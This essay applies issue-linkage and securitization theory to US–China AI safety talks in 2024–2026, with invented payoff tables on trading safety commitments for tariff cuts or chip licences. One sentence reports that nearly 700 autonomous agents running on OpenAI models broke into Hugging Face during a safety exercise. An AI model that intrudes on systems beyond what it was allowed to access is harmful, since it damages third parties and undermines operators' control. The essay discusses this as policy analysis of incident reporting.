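# Issue Linkage and Securitization in US–China Talks on AI Safety

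## The US–China AI talks and the two theories

The United States and China have talked on and off about the dangers of artificial intelligence since May 2024. In these talks, AI safety means stopping criminals and other hostile groups from misusing powerful AI systems, and keeping the systems under human control. So far, the two governments have only set up a dialogue, promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents, and reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. One American official has described that understanding, but neither government has published it.

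The United States and China are holding AI talks at the same time as disputes over tariffs, farm goods and the sale of American AI chips. They are also rivals who each treat AI as a source of national power. Two theories from international relations are relevant. Issue-linkage theory concerns what happens when governments tie one negotiation to another. Securitization theory concerns how a subject comes to be treated as a security matter, and how that affects ordinary bargaining and technical exchange.

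### What the two governments have agreed

The first US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in California the previous November. White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by a Chinese foreign ministry official. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office, partly because they had come to discuss different things. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did so at a leaders' meeting in Lima, outside the Geneva format.

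The subject returned with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the delegations were discussing "guardrails" and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said China was interested because the United States was ahead. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke less specifically of "constructive exchanges" on AI, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing the technology.

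The two governments' accounts of the visit hardly overlapped on trade. The White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, but did not mention tariffs. China's commerce ministry announced mutual tariff cuts without giving details, as Fortune (2026) noted in comparing the two accounts. Each government publishes the parts it likes, which is a reason for caution when only one has described an agreement.

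The promised dialogue took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described it as the first on AI under the Trump administration. The New York talks were mainly about economic issues. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), the officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns as part of their preparations for the summit.

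The Washington summit then produced the two governments' only written commitments on AI since Trump returned to office. Under the seventh item in China's list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same wording, except that the dialogue is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", the incidents are "SI incidents", and the next exchange would come "by" November.

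The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, whereas technical writers use it for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Trump prefers the term because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and went on writing "AI" in its own documents. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's summary, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), adds one substantive point, that the leaders agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Otherwise the two texts commit the governments to the same two things, neither of which is a rule about what anyone may build.

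Even the incident channel is mostly undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. One plausible trigger had already occurred that summer, when nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such intrusions were a likely subject for notification. He said each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical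 or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue's purpose in a New York speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

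Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These commitments differ, since an AI system that picks a target in a small skirmish would fall under the first and quite possibly outside the second.

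No text settles which one the leaders meant. For now the agreement rests on Bessent's account, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed a broader and softer statement from Xi. He said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and should ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is a goal that covers civilian systems as well as weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work in practice or who would check compliance.

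*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gives 27 November as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi also expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne's report, the Miami meeting is due to cover trade, specifically the final form of the tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

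### Five terms

*Issue linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another. The European Union, for example, links visas to deportations. Under a 2019 rule, it can make visas slower and more expensive for citizens of countries that do not cooperate in taking back deported nationals. It used the rule against The Gambia in 2021.

*Tactical linkage* joins issues that have no substantive connection, only to gain leverage or balance a deal. For example, a government might hold up a fisheries agreement that its neighbour wants until the neighbour promises to support the government's bid for a seat on the UN Security Council.

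*Substantive linkage* joins issues whose effects depend on each other. When Canada and the United States negotiated the Columbia River Treaty of 1961, they dealt with floods and electricity together, because the same Canadian dams would hold back floodwater and regulate the flow through American turbines downstream. It can be hard for outsiders to tell substantive linkage from tactical linkage, since a negotiator who only wants leverage has an incentive to claim that the issues depend on each other.

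*Compartmentalization*, the opposite policy, means keeping one issue separate, so that disputes elsewhere do not affect it and nobody uses it as a bargaining chip. For example, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January since 1992, including the January after they fought over Kargil in 1999.

*Securitization* is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Finland, for example, handled asylum seekers at its Russian border under ordinary law until late 2023. Then its government described the arrivals as a hostile Russian operation and closed the crossings, and in 2024 parliament passed a law that lets border guards turn people away without examining their asylum claims. An issue can be securitized whether or not the threat is real, as long as someone with authority presents it as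 a threat, an audience accepts this, and measures become possible that were not possible before.

### A channel that the Treasury runs

Diplomats and national security staff handled the Geneva meeting, but the officials who negotiate tariffs have run the 2026 talks. In New York, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, headed the Chinese side. The official dispatch, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes consultations on economic and trade issues and covers AI in one sentence at the end. Preparations for the November round have also gone through the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to 聯合新聞網. In his 10 November speech, Bessent moved from the AI dialogue to tariff cuts and China's promised purchases of farm goods,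 all of which he is responsible for.

The published outcomes contain the same mixture. China's list from Washington places the AI dialogue two items below a tariff reduction on $30 billion of goods and directly above the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Both governments put everything under one slogan, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The slogan dates from May, when The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit attached it to "fairness and reciprocity". By September both sides had added "respect", which Wang Yi took to include respect for each other's core interests and major concerns.

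The evidence does not show that AI safety is already part of a trade bargain. Linkage requires one side to make its agreement on AI depend on something it gains or loses elsewhere, and China's list contains no such condition. Greer said in September that advanced chips, the most obvious thing to trade for a safety commitment, had not been part of the talks. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reported that he called them "the crown jewels of American technology". In Shenzhen the understanding on military AI came out of a meeting that yielded no announced trade agreement, three days after the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect it. An understanding on AI without a trade agreement would be surprising if progress on AI depended strictly on progress in trade,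 but an unwritten understanding commits both sides to little, so it is only weak evidence against linkage.

The Treasury may also have been given the AI talks simply because Bessent and Greer already had a working channel to He Lifeng. Greer remarked that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call when something goes wrong. The two militaries have a separate project, a memorandum on crisis communication, which appears in China's account of the summit apart from the AI dialogue.

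Linkage would be easy under this arrangement because the same few people handle tariffs, agriculture and AI. They can offer a concession on one in exchange for a concession on another without bringing in a second ministry. The arrangement also makes the AI dialogue vulnerable, since it would lose the mechanism that prepares its meetings if the trade talks broke down. Public documents are weak evidence about private bargaining, because a negotiator who had obtained a safety promise in return for a tariff cut might well prefer not to publicize it.

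The issues could also be linked more loosely. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that the two sides might start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or semiconductors, and that results there could build trust. Soybean talks would then prepare the two sides for the harder subjects, with no conditions attached to either.

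### Why AI chips belong to both disputes

A company builds a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and then needs more chips to serve its users. The number and quality of chips a company can get therefore roughly limit how capable its models can be and how many copies it can run. The American firm Nvidia designs the leading chips. Chinese firms make their own, which Bessent thinks are probably many years behind.

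Trade negotiators see AI chips as an export like any other, only more valuable. American companies want to sell them, and China objects to the US export controls that require a licence for such sales or forbid them. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent says they have ordered few.

People worried about safety care about the same chips because they determine who can build the most powerful systems, and so who could lose control of one or use it to do harm. Chips are also easier to control than trained models. A government can stop a shipment at a port and an inspector can count machines in a data centre, while a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Renting complicates this, because a Chinese company can use chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. The Commerce Department's November rule addresses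 that gap.

Chips therefore make the connection between trade and AI safety partly substantive. Chip exports affect what China can build, and hence what a Chinese promise about its most advanced models would cover. Tying a safety commitment to soybean purchases, by contrast, would be tactical linkage, since soybeans have no effect on how dangerous an AI model is. However, American officials already describe the chips as a security matter, and Greer's phrase "crown jewels" implies something that is not for sale.

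The question for issue linkage theory is when tying AI safety to tariffs, chips or other issues helps the two governments reach a lasting agreement and when it prevents one. The question for securitization theory is whether treating AI as a matter of national security rules out a separate technical track, on which specialists from both countries would compare tests of advanced models and report accidents to each other regardless of how the trade talks are going.

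## How a package deal can make or break an agreement

A package deal is a set of concessions on several issues that each side accepts or refuses as a whole. It can get a government to sign something it dislikes. If China expects to lose from a safety commitment, it has no reason to agree to that commitment alone, but it might do so in exchange for something it wanted more.

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett (1979) observed that most of the linkages then in the news were attempts by countries to use their bargaining power from one area in others. They argued that governments could also link issues out of mutual interest, and explained how using the economic theory of exchange. Two people who value the same goods differently can both gain by trading them, and two governments can gain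 by trading concessions in the same way.

### Adding an issue

Suppose the United States wants both countries to test their most capable AI models before release and to tell each other about dangerous results, while China wants a cut in American tariffs. The invented numbers below show how much better or worse off each government thinks a measure would leave it, compared with having no agreement. China's −3 on safety might reflect a fear of showing a rival what its companies can and cannot do.

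| | United States | China | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety commitment | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Tariff cut | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| Safety commitment and tariff cut | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Demand on Taiwan | −10 | +5 | −5 |
| All three | −9 | +8 | −1 |

China refuses the safety commitment and the United States refuses the tariff cut when each is proposed separately, but both accept a package that combines them.

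The safety commitment has a positive joint total even without a tariff deal. The two sides only need a way to move some of the American gain to China. If the United States could pay China 4 units in cash, each side would come out 1 ahead with no change to tariffs. But a president seems unlikely to ask Congress for money to pay Beijing to test its AI models. *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations* (Willett, 1980) recommends linkage for this situation, in which governments cannot pay each other directly and the losers on one issue are the winners on another.

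The size of the tariff cut matters too. If the United States offers only half the cut, China gains 3 on tariffs but loses 3 on safety, so it has no reason to sign. If the cut grows to one and a quarter times its original size, the United States loses as much on tariffs as it gains on safety. Any cut between these sizes leaves both governments better off. Negotiation scholars call this range the *zone of possible agreement*.

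A simple test shows whether such a zone exists. Let the safety commitment be worth *a* to the United States and cost China *b*, and let the tariff cut cost the United States *c* and be worth *d* to China. If negotiators can make the tariff cut any size they like, some size benefits both sides exactly when *a/b* is greater than *c/d*. Here 5/3 is greater than 4/6, so such a size exists. If the tariff cut cost the United States 5 and gave China only 3, the two ratios would be equal, and no tariff cut would benefit both sides because they would place the same relative value on the two issues.

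By this test, a concession can also be quite wasteful and still make a deal possible. A concession that meant a loss of 4.5 for the United States and a gain of only 3.5 for China would be a net loss on its own, but combined with the safety commitment it would leave each side 0.5 better off.

All this assumes that the issues do not affect each other, so their values can be added up. That is reasonable for tariffs or soybeans, but much less so for AI chips, because selling them would change how much a safety commitment was worth.

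### Taking an issue out

Now suppose that China also demands an American concession on Taiwan, such as an end to arms sales. This is worth +5 to China and −10 to the United States. The package now leaves the United States at −9. Even if China could transfer its whole gain of 8 to the United States, the United States would still be at −1. The only ways to save the deal are to drop Taiwan or to add another issue with a large enough joint gain.

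Adding an issue can also create a problem that negotiators can fix. Suppose that instead of the Taiwan demand, China asks for something worth +4 to itself and −2 to the United States. The joint total rises from 4 to 6, but the United States drops to −1 and refuses. Negotiators can rescue this deal by reducing the tariff cut by a little more than a quarter. With Taiwan in the package, the United States would still be at −5 even if they dropped the tariff cut entirely.

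In *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983), the Harvard negotiation scholar James Sebenius treated the issues, and even the parties, as things that negotiators choose. He argued that adding or subtracting an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a zone of possible agreement.

Adding an issue helps when the reluctant side would gain more from it than it would lose from the rest of the deal, and the other side would lose less from it than it would gain from the rest. Removing an issue is better when one side would lose more from it than it would gain from the rest of the package, and the side that wants it would still gain without it. A package is easy to break when one side gains little from it. In the example, the United States gains only 1 from the safety commitment and tariff cut together, so it would reject the deal if a new demand made it lose more than 1 without compensation.

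The Iran nuclear talks are an example of rivals leaving issues out of a deal. Before the 2015 agreement between Iran and the major powers, Sebenius and Singh pointed out that years of diplomacy might have failed simply because no deal existed that both sides would prefer to having none, rather than because of hostility or clumsy negotiating. They looked at each side's interests and its alternatives to a deal. Those alternatives can change, and by 2015 sanctions had made Iran's much worse. The agreement exchanged limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions and left out Iran's support for armed groups in the region. Including that support would probably have made agreement impossible, but leaving it out gave the agreement's American opponents one of their main complaints, and Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

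Negotiating a package also takes effort. The economists Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that Tollison and Willett stressed this, as did Sebenius. Each new issue brings in more officials and more people who can object. If the work of adding tariffs to the safety talks reduced each government's gain by 1 unit, the American gain in the example would be gone.

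For this reason Willett saw international cooperation as a scarce resource that governments should use where it does the most good. He was sceptical of detailed formal agreements, and argued that governments might achieve more on exchange rates with vague shared principles and frequent informal discussion. The US–China AI dialogue, with its planned exchange of best practices, is closer to this informal approach than to a package deal.

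A real negotiator also has to guess the other side's numbers. China has a reason to claim that a safety commitment would leave it 8 worse off, because that would justify asking for a bigger tariff cut. If the United States believes the claim, it may wrongly conclude that no deal is possible and give up.

### Why Haas distrusted tactical packages

Tollison and Willett's argument applies equally to unrelated issues. The political scientist Ernst Haas was more interested in whether such a package would last. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), he argued that governments' interests depend partly on what they know. As knowledge and objectives change, governments change their minds about what the issues are and which belong together.

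Haas thought tactical linkage less stable than substantive linkage because the parties share no understanding of why the issues should go together. Each keeps its side of the bargain only while it still gains from the exchange. If a new American president in the example were more protectionist and valued the tariff cut at −7 instead of −4, the package would be worth −2 to the United States. Because tariffs don't affect AI safety, the president could cancel the cut without worrying about what else that would damage. Substantive linkage gives the parties a further reason to stay. If the United States withdrew from the flood-control half of its Columbia River bargain with Canada, it would still need the same Canadian dams for its electricity.

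A tactical package can also break down when a leader cannot get people at home to carry it out. In one of the best-known cases, President Richard Nixon agreed in 1969 to return Okinawa to Japan, and he believed that Prime Minister Satō Eisaku had promised to limit Japanese textile exports in exchange. The textile companies saw no reason to accept limits for the sake of Okinawa, and Satō could not make them. Nixon got his limits only in late 1971, after threatening to impose quotas. An unwritten exchange between Trump and Xi could run into the same problem.

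Haas's own example was the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, which he called a case of "premature" packaging. He saw the package as a bargaining strategy of weaker countries, which had combined issues with little in common except water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls it "really wrong". The blogger has a good case, since a country that controls fishing in a stretch of sea may later interfere with ships passing through it.

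The outcome gives each view some support. The talks produced a single convention in 1982, which countries must accept more or less whole. Its rules on navigation and fishing zones have lasted, but the United States and several other industrial countries stayed out because of its rules on deep-seabed mining, which developing countries had fought for. Negotiators rewrote the mining rules in 1994, just before the convention took effect, but the United States has never joined.

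### Trade offers in alliance talks

It is hard to test whether linkage works because archives contain much more about the treaties governments signed than about the ones they didn't. Researchers who look only at signed treaties cannot tell whether an offer of trade made a signature more likely. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Paul Poast (2012) searched diplomatic histories for failed negotiations over European military alliances and added them to an existing database of alliance treaties. Alliances and trade agreements suit this test because governments usually negotiate them separately, so combining them is clearly a choice.

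Poast then used a method called matching. He paired negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar ones that did not, and compared how often each kind ended in an alliance. He found that trade offers made agreement substantially more likely between 1860 and 1945. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

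That is a big effect, but it may be overstated. Historians may not have recorded trade offers in talks that failed, which would make offers look more successful than they were. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with his data was 23 points. Governments may also add trade terms mainly to talks that are already going well. Matching corrects for this only to the extent that the researcher measured the factors that made those talks go well.

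His data also contain very few cases of linkage. They cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 failed. Only 20 of the 308 included an economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid. If linkage is so useful, it is odd that governments rarely tried it. Perhaps it causes more political trouble at home than the arithmetic suggests, or perhaps negotiators worry that such an offer will make them look desperate.

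When Poast later looked at 1815 to 1859, he found the reverse. Trade offers reduced the chance of an alliance by 51 percentage points, though he warned that the sample was too small to take the number very seriously. His explanation is that European governments did not value trade agreements much until Britain and France signed theirs in 1860. This fits the arithmetic, since an extra issue helps only if the other side wants it, and an unwelcome one can do harm. In 1816, for instance, Spain asked Britain for help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain insisted that Spain open the colonies to British trade, and Spain refused.

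Poast's later book makes trade look secondary. According to an International Security Studies Forum roundtable on the book, alliance talks depend mainly on whether the parties agree about whom they would fight and how, and on whether they have attractive alternatives. Talks tend to succeed when the parties agree, and to fail when they disagree and have such alternatives.

The negotiators Poast studied were at least considering fighting on the same side. The United States and China share an interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals, which is a little like having a common enemy, but each one's main military worry is the other. So I would treat the 36 points as evidence that a concession on trade can win a concession on security, not as an estimate of how often it would do so between these two governments.

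### Farm trade and the Anglo-Japanese alliance

The example so far gives each government a single number for each issue. Willett warned against treating nations as unified rational actors, because small groups of producers organise and lobby more easily than large groups of consumers. The American total of +1 combines a safety benefit spread thinly over everyone with a tariff loss that falls on particular manufacturers. Those manufacturers are more likely to lobby their senators than the people who would benefit from safer AI are.

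In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Christina Davis (2004) studied how packages can change this domestic contest. She chose farm trade because governments have been especially unwilling to open it to imports, and analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. She found that farm concessions were more likely when the institution hosting the talks tied agriculture to industrial goods. She argues, as she had in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), that the wider stakes bring in new lobbyists. A Japanese carmaker, for example, has little reason to lobby for rice imports unless its own access to foreign markets depends on them.

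Two rounds of trade talks illustrate the difference. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, governments made great progress on industrial tariffs but treated farming as a side issue. *Agricultural Trade*, Leonard Schoppa's review of Davis's book on the subject, recounts that Europe refused to change its farm policy and Japan kept quotas on goods from rice to canned pineapples. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, governments had to accept the results on farming and industry together. Japan opened its rice market a little, and Europe agreed to cut its farm subsidies.

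Davis inferred linkage from the institutional setting of the talks instead of recording whether anyone had made an offer, so some of the effect may come from other features of those institutions. The countries she studied were also military allies, and their long-established trade rules made it credible that a country refusing to make concessions on farming would lose its industrial gains. The US–China AI dialogue has nothing comparable, since neither government has published a condition tying it to the tariff cuts. According to *Levels of Linkage*, a study of bargaining in international institutions, concessions traded across separate agreements are harder to implement and enforce than those traded within one.

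Davis's *Linkage Diplomacy* (2009) examines an exchange between security and economics, which is closer to the AI case. It covers economic negotiations between Britain and Japan while they were allies, from 1902 to 1923. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, but competition between British and Japanese companies limited how much it could give. In tariff negotiations, where business had more influence, Britain instead used the alliance as leverage to make Japan reciprocate.

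This case covers one pair of countries over two decades, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. It is still a discouraging precedent, because commercial competition got in the way even between allies. The United States and China compete in the same industry that a safety commitment would cover. Davis also found that involving the legislature pushed governments towards using security ties for economic gain. If Congress took a larger part in the AI talks, Washington might use safety cooperation to seek economic concessions.

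### The same arithmetic between rivals

Rivalry also changes how governments value a deal. A government that sees another as a threat may count part of the other's gains as its own loss, which scholars call a concern with *relative gains*. In the example, the package gave the United States +1 and China +3. Suppose each government subtracts half of what the other gains. The United States then gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and refuses a deal it would have accepted from a country it does not see as a threat, such as Canada.

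A smaller tariff cut can still rescue the deal. With four-fifths of the original cut, each side gains 1.8 from the package and still has 0.9 left after subtracting half of the other's gain. But the range of acceptable cuts is narrower. Without that subtraction, any cut between 50% and 125% of the original size would satisfy both governments. With it, the cut has to be between about 69% and 93%, and the negotiators have to find that range while each side has reason to exaggerate its costs.

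## Trading chips for safety commitments

In a *chips for safety* deal, the United States would loosen its export controls on AI chips and China would accept safety commitments in return. Neither government could simply add up its gains and losses, as it could in the tariff example, because the chips would help Chinese companies build stronger models and so add to the danger that the commitments address.

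### A payment that adds to the danger

The invented numbers below keep the earlier values for the safety commitment but replace the tariff cut with licences for Chinese companies to buy American chips. The licences are worth −2 to the United States before counting the extra danger, perhaps because American AI companies are short of chips themselves and Congress would object to the sales. The letter *d* stands for the extra danger to the United States from stronger Chinese AI, for example in cyberattacks or on the battlefield.

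| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety commitment | +5 | −3 |
| Chip licences | −2 | +6 |
| Extra danger from stronger Chinese AI | −*d* | 0 |
| Package | 3 − *d* | +3 |

The United States gains from the package only if *d* is below 3. If *d* is 4, its net payoff is −1 and it refuses. American officials can estimate the harm from a tariff cut mainly by working out which industries would suffer, but to estimate the harm from the chips, they have to predict what Chinese companies would build with them and how the Chinese government would use the results.

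The chips could also make the safety commitment more valuable. A promise to test models before release matters much more once a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose the chips create an extra danger of 4 but raise the value of the commitment from 5 to 7, because it covers stronger models. The United States then gets 7 − 2 − 4 = +1 and accepts. The 2-point rise in value has the same effect as lowering *d* from 4 to 2.

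A safety commitment reduces *d* only by removing some of the danger that the chips created, so it cannot normally push *d* below zero. Testing before release might keep a criminal from using a Chinese model to design a pathogen, but it would not stop the Chinese military from using the same model against the United States. If military use accounts for most of *d*, the commitment offsets little of it.

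### Smaller and staged shipments

The United States could also sell fewer chips. Suppose *d* is 4 for the full quantity, and the cost, the danger and China's gain all shrink in proportion to the quantity. With 60% of the chips, the United States gets 5 − 3.6 = +1.4 and China gets 3.6 − 3 = +0.6. Any quantity between a half and five-sixths of the full quantity leaves both better off. If negotiators can choose the quantity, a deal is possible whenever *d* for the full quantity is below 8, rather than only when it is below 3.

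The actual danger is unlikely to shrink so evenly, because a single shipment could matter a great deal if it gave a Chinese company enough chips to train a leading model.

Spreading the shipments over time limits what the United States would lose if China took the chips and abandoned its promise. If the United States delivered the 60% at once and China then stopped testing, the United States would lose 3.6 and get nothing. If it delivered three equal batches, each after a completed round of Chinese testing, it would lose at most 1.2 from a broken promise. American officials could also watch how much the first batch strengthened Chinese models, and stop if *d* turned out to be larger than they had thought. China would have less reason to keep testing after the last batch, because it would have no more chips to wait for.

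### Mallaby's sweetener

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, initially supported the chip controls because he expected them to give the United States a big lead, but he has since changed his mind. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he told The Wire China that China was only six months behind. He said that loosening the controls would be worth considering if a safety agreement required that "sweetener".

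Mallaby's main worry is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best ones come from China. A user can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch off a copy that a criminal is using. Mallaby would like both governments to review powerful models before release and to stop companies from publishing the weights. He thinks other countries would have to go along, since only the United States and China have AI industries that could stand on their own.

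He would have the United States loosen the controls only in exchange for something, and he thinks talks could begin with the controls still in place. He admits he is not at all certain of getting a deal. His impression that people in China care about AI safety comes from about 30 conversations over eight days, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

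Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, doubts that the United States needs to offer China anything in exchange for safety commitments. In a debate with Mallaby on the podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he argued that no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build, so the two rivals could agree on that while competing fiercely over everything else. In the example, China's −3 would then be a positive number, and the United States could get the commitment without selling any chips.

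This argument works well for biological weapons but less well for open-weight models, which help Chinese companies win users abroad. Mallaby suggested that China might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let companies release it to foreigners, since trouble in Western computer systems might suit Beijing. Chips might be worth offering in exchange for a promise that China would not otherwise make.

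### Whether a purchased commitment would work

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the United States should again refuse to trade chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he argues that the two governments now have a better reason to talk, because China has begun to take extreme risks seriously on its own account. He cites Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for such risks.

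His colleague Matt Sheehan worries about the quality of safety work done in exchange for chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he wrote that the safety problem keeps changing and that progress requires a lasting desire to solve it, so safety work offered as a "half-hearted concession" would not succeed. He would walk away from the talks if Chinese officials only wanted chips.

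Some critics of export controls also oppose trading them for safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour looser controls but would keep them off the agenda of the AI dialogue.

Sheehan's objection is strong for testing. A laboratory that resents a test can run it carelessly and report that its model passed, and outsiders might never find out. The best reply is to trade chips for commitments that do not depend on enthusiasm and that outsiders can check, such as not publishing a model's weights. Iran accepted nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief, not out of conviction, yet international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to them while the United States remained in the deal. Such trades can sometimes secure restraint, though they probably cannot produce good safety research.

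Another objection is that the United States cannot recall American chips once they are running in a Chinese data centre, while China could drop its promise at any time. Delivering the chips in stages limits the loss, and renting access to them could limit it further. McGuire told Mallaby that there had once been an argument for letting Chinese companies train models on American cloud services, because the United States could cut off access at any moment.

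The United States could now offer China access to rented computing power in exchange for safety commitments. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that a rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November will require data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Washington could grant some of those licences and withdraw them if China broke its commitments.

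Renting chips to China is safer for Washington than selling them because the United States can cut off access, but this also makes renting unattractive to Beijing. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, says that the Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because the United States could exploit the dependence at any time.

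Delivered chips fall behind newer ones. McGuire estimated that the best chip from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was about five times worse than Nvidia's best and would be 17 times worse in two years. If he is right, China would keep wanting newer American chips, and the United States could attach conditions to each sale. China would still have any models it had already trained on earlier chips.

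Verification is the hardest problem. McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any safety agreement with China would be impossible to verify. He is too pessimistic about models that companies release. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could also repeat the safety tests that a Chinese company claimed to have run on such a model.

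McGuire has a much better case for models that a laboratory keeps to itself or the military uses in secret, which may account for a large part of *d*. There is also a conflict with Mallaby's main aim, because if China agreed to stop publishing model weights, criminals could no longer download its best models, but American testers would find them harder to examine.

### How far the controls slow China

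Much of the argument over trading chips for safety commitments depends on how much US export controls slow Chinese AI. If they make little difference, lifting them would add little danger, but if they hold China back by a year or more, the United States would be giving up much of its lead in exchange for a safety commitment.

McGuire and Mallaby give similar estimates of the present gap. The table compares these with several others. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted DeepSeek's own assessment of its V4 model, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the average gap since 2023. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported the view of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. For the newest models, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave a more recent Epoch figure and its own estimate of where the gap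 might be heading.

| Estimate | How far China trails |
|---|---|
| Mallaby, first half of 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| McGuire, May 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek on V4, in Council on Foreign Relations | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Sacks, June 2026, in Axios | 6 to 9 months |
| Epoch on GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, in Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months |
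| Tom's Hardware, late November 2026 | up to 9 months |

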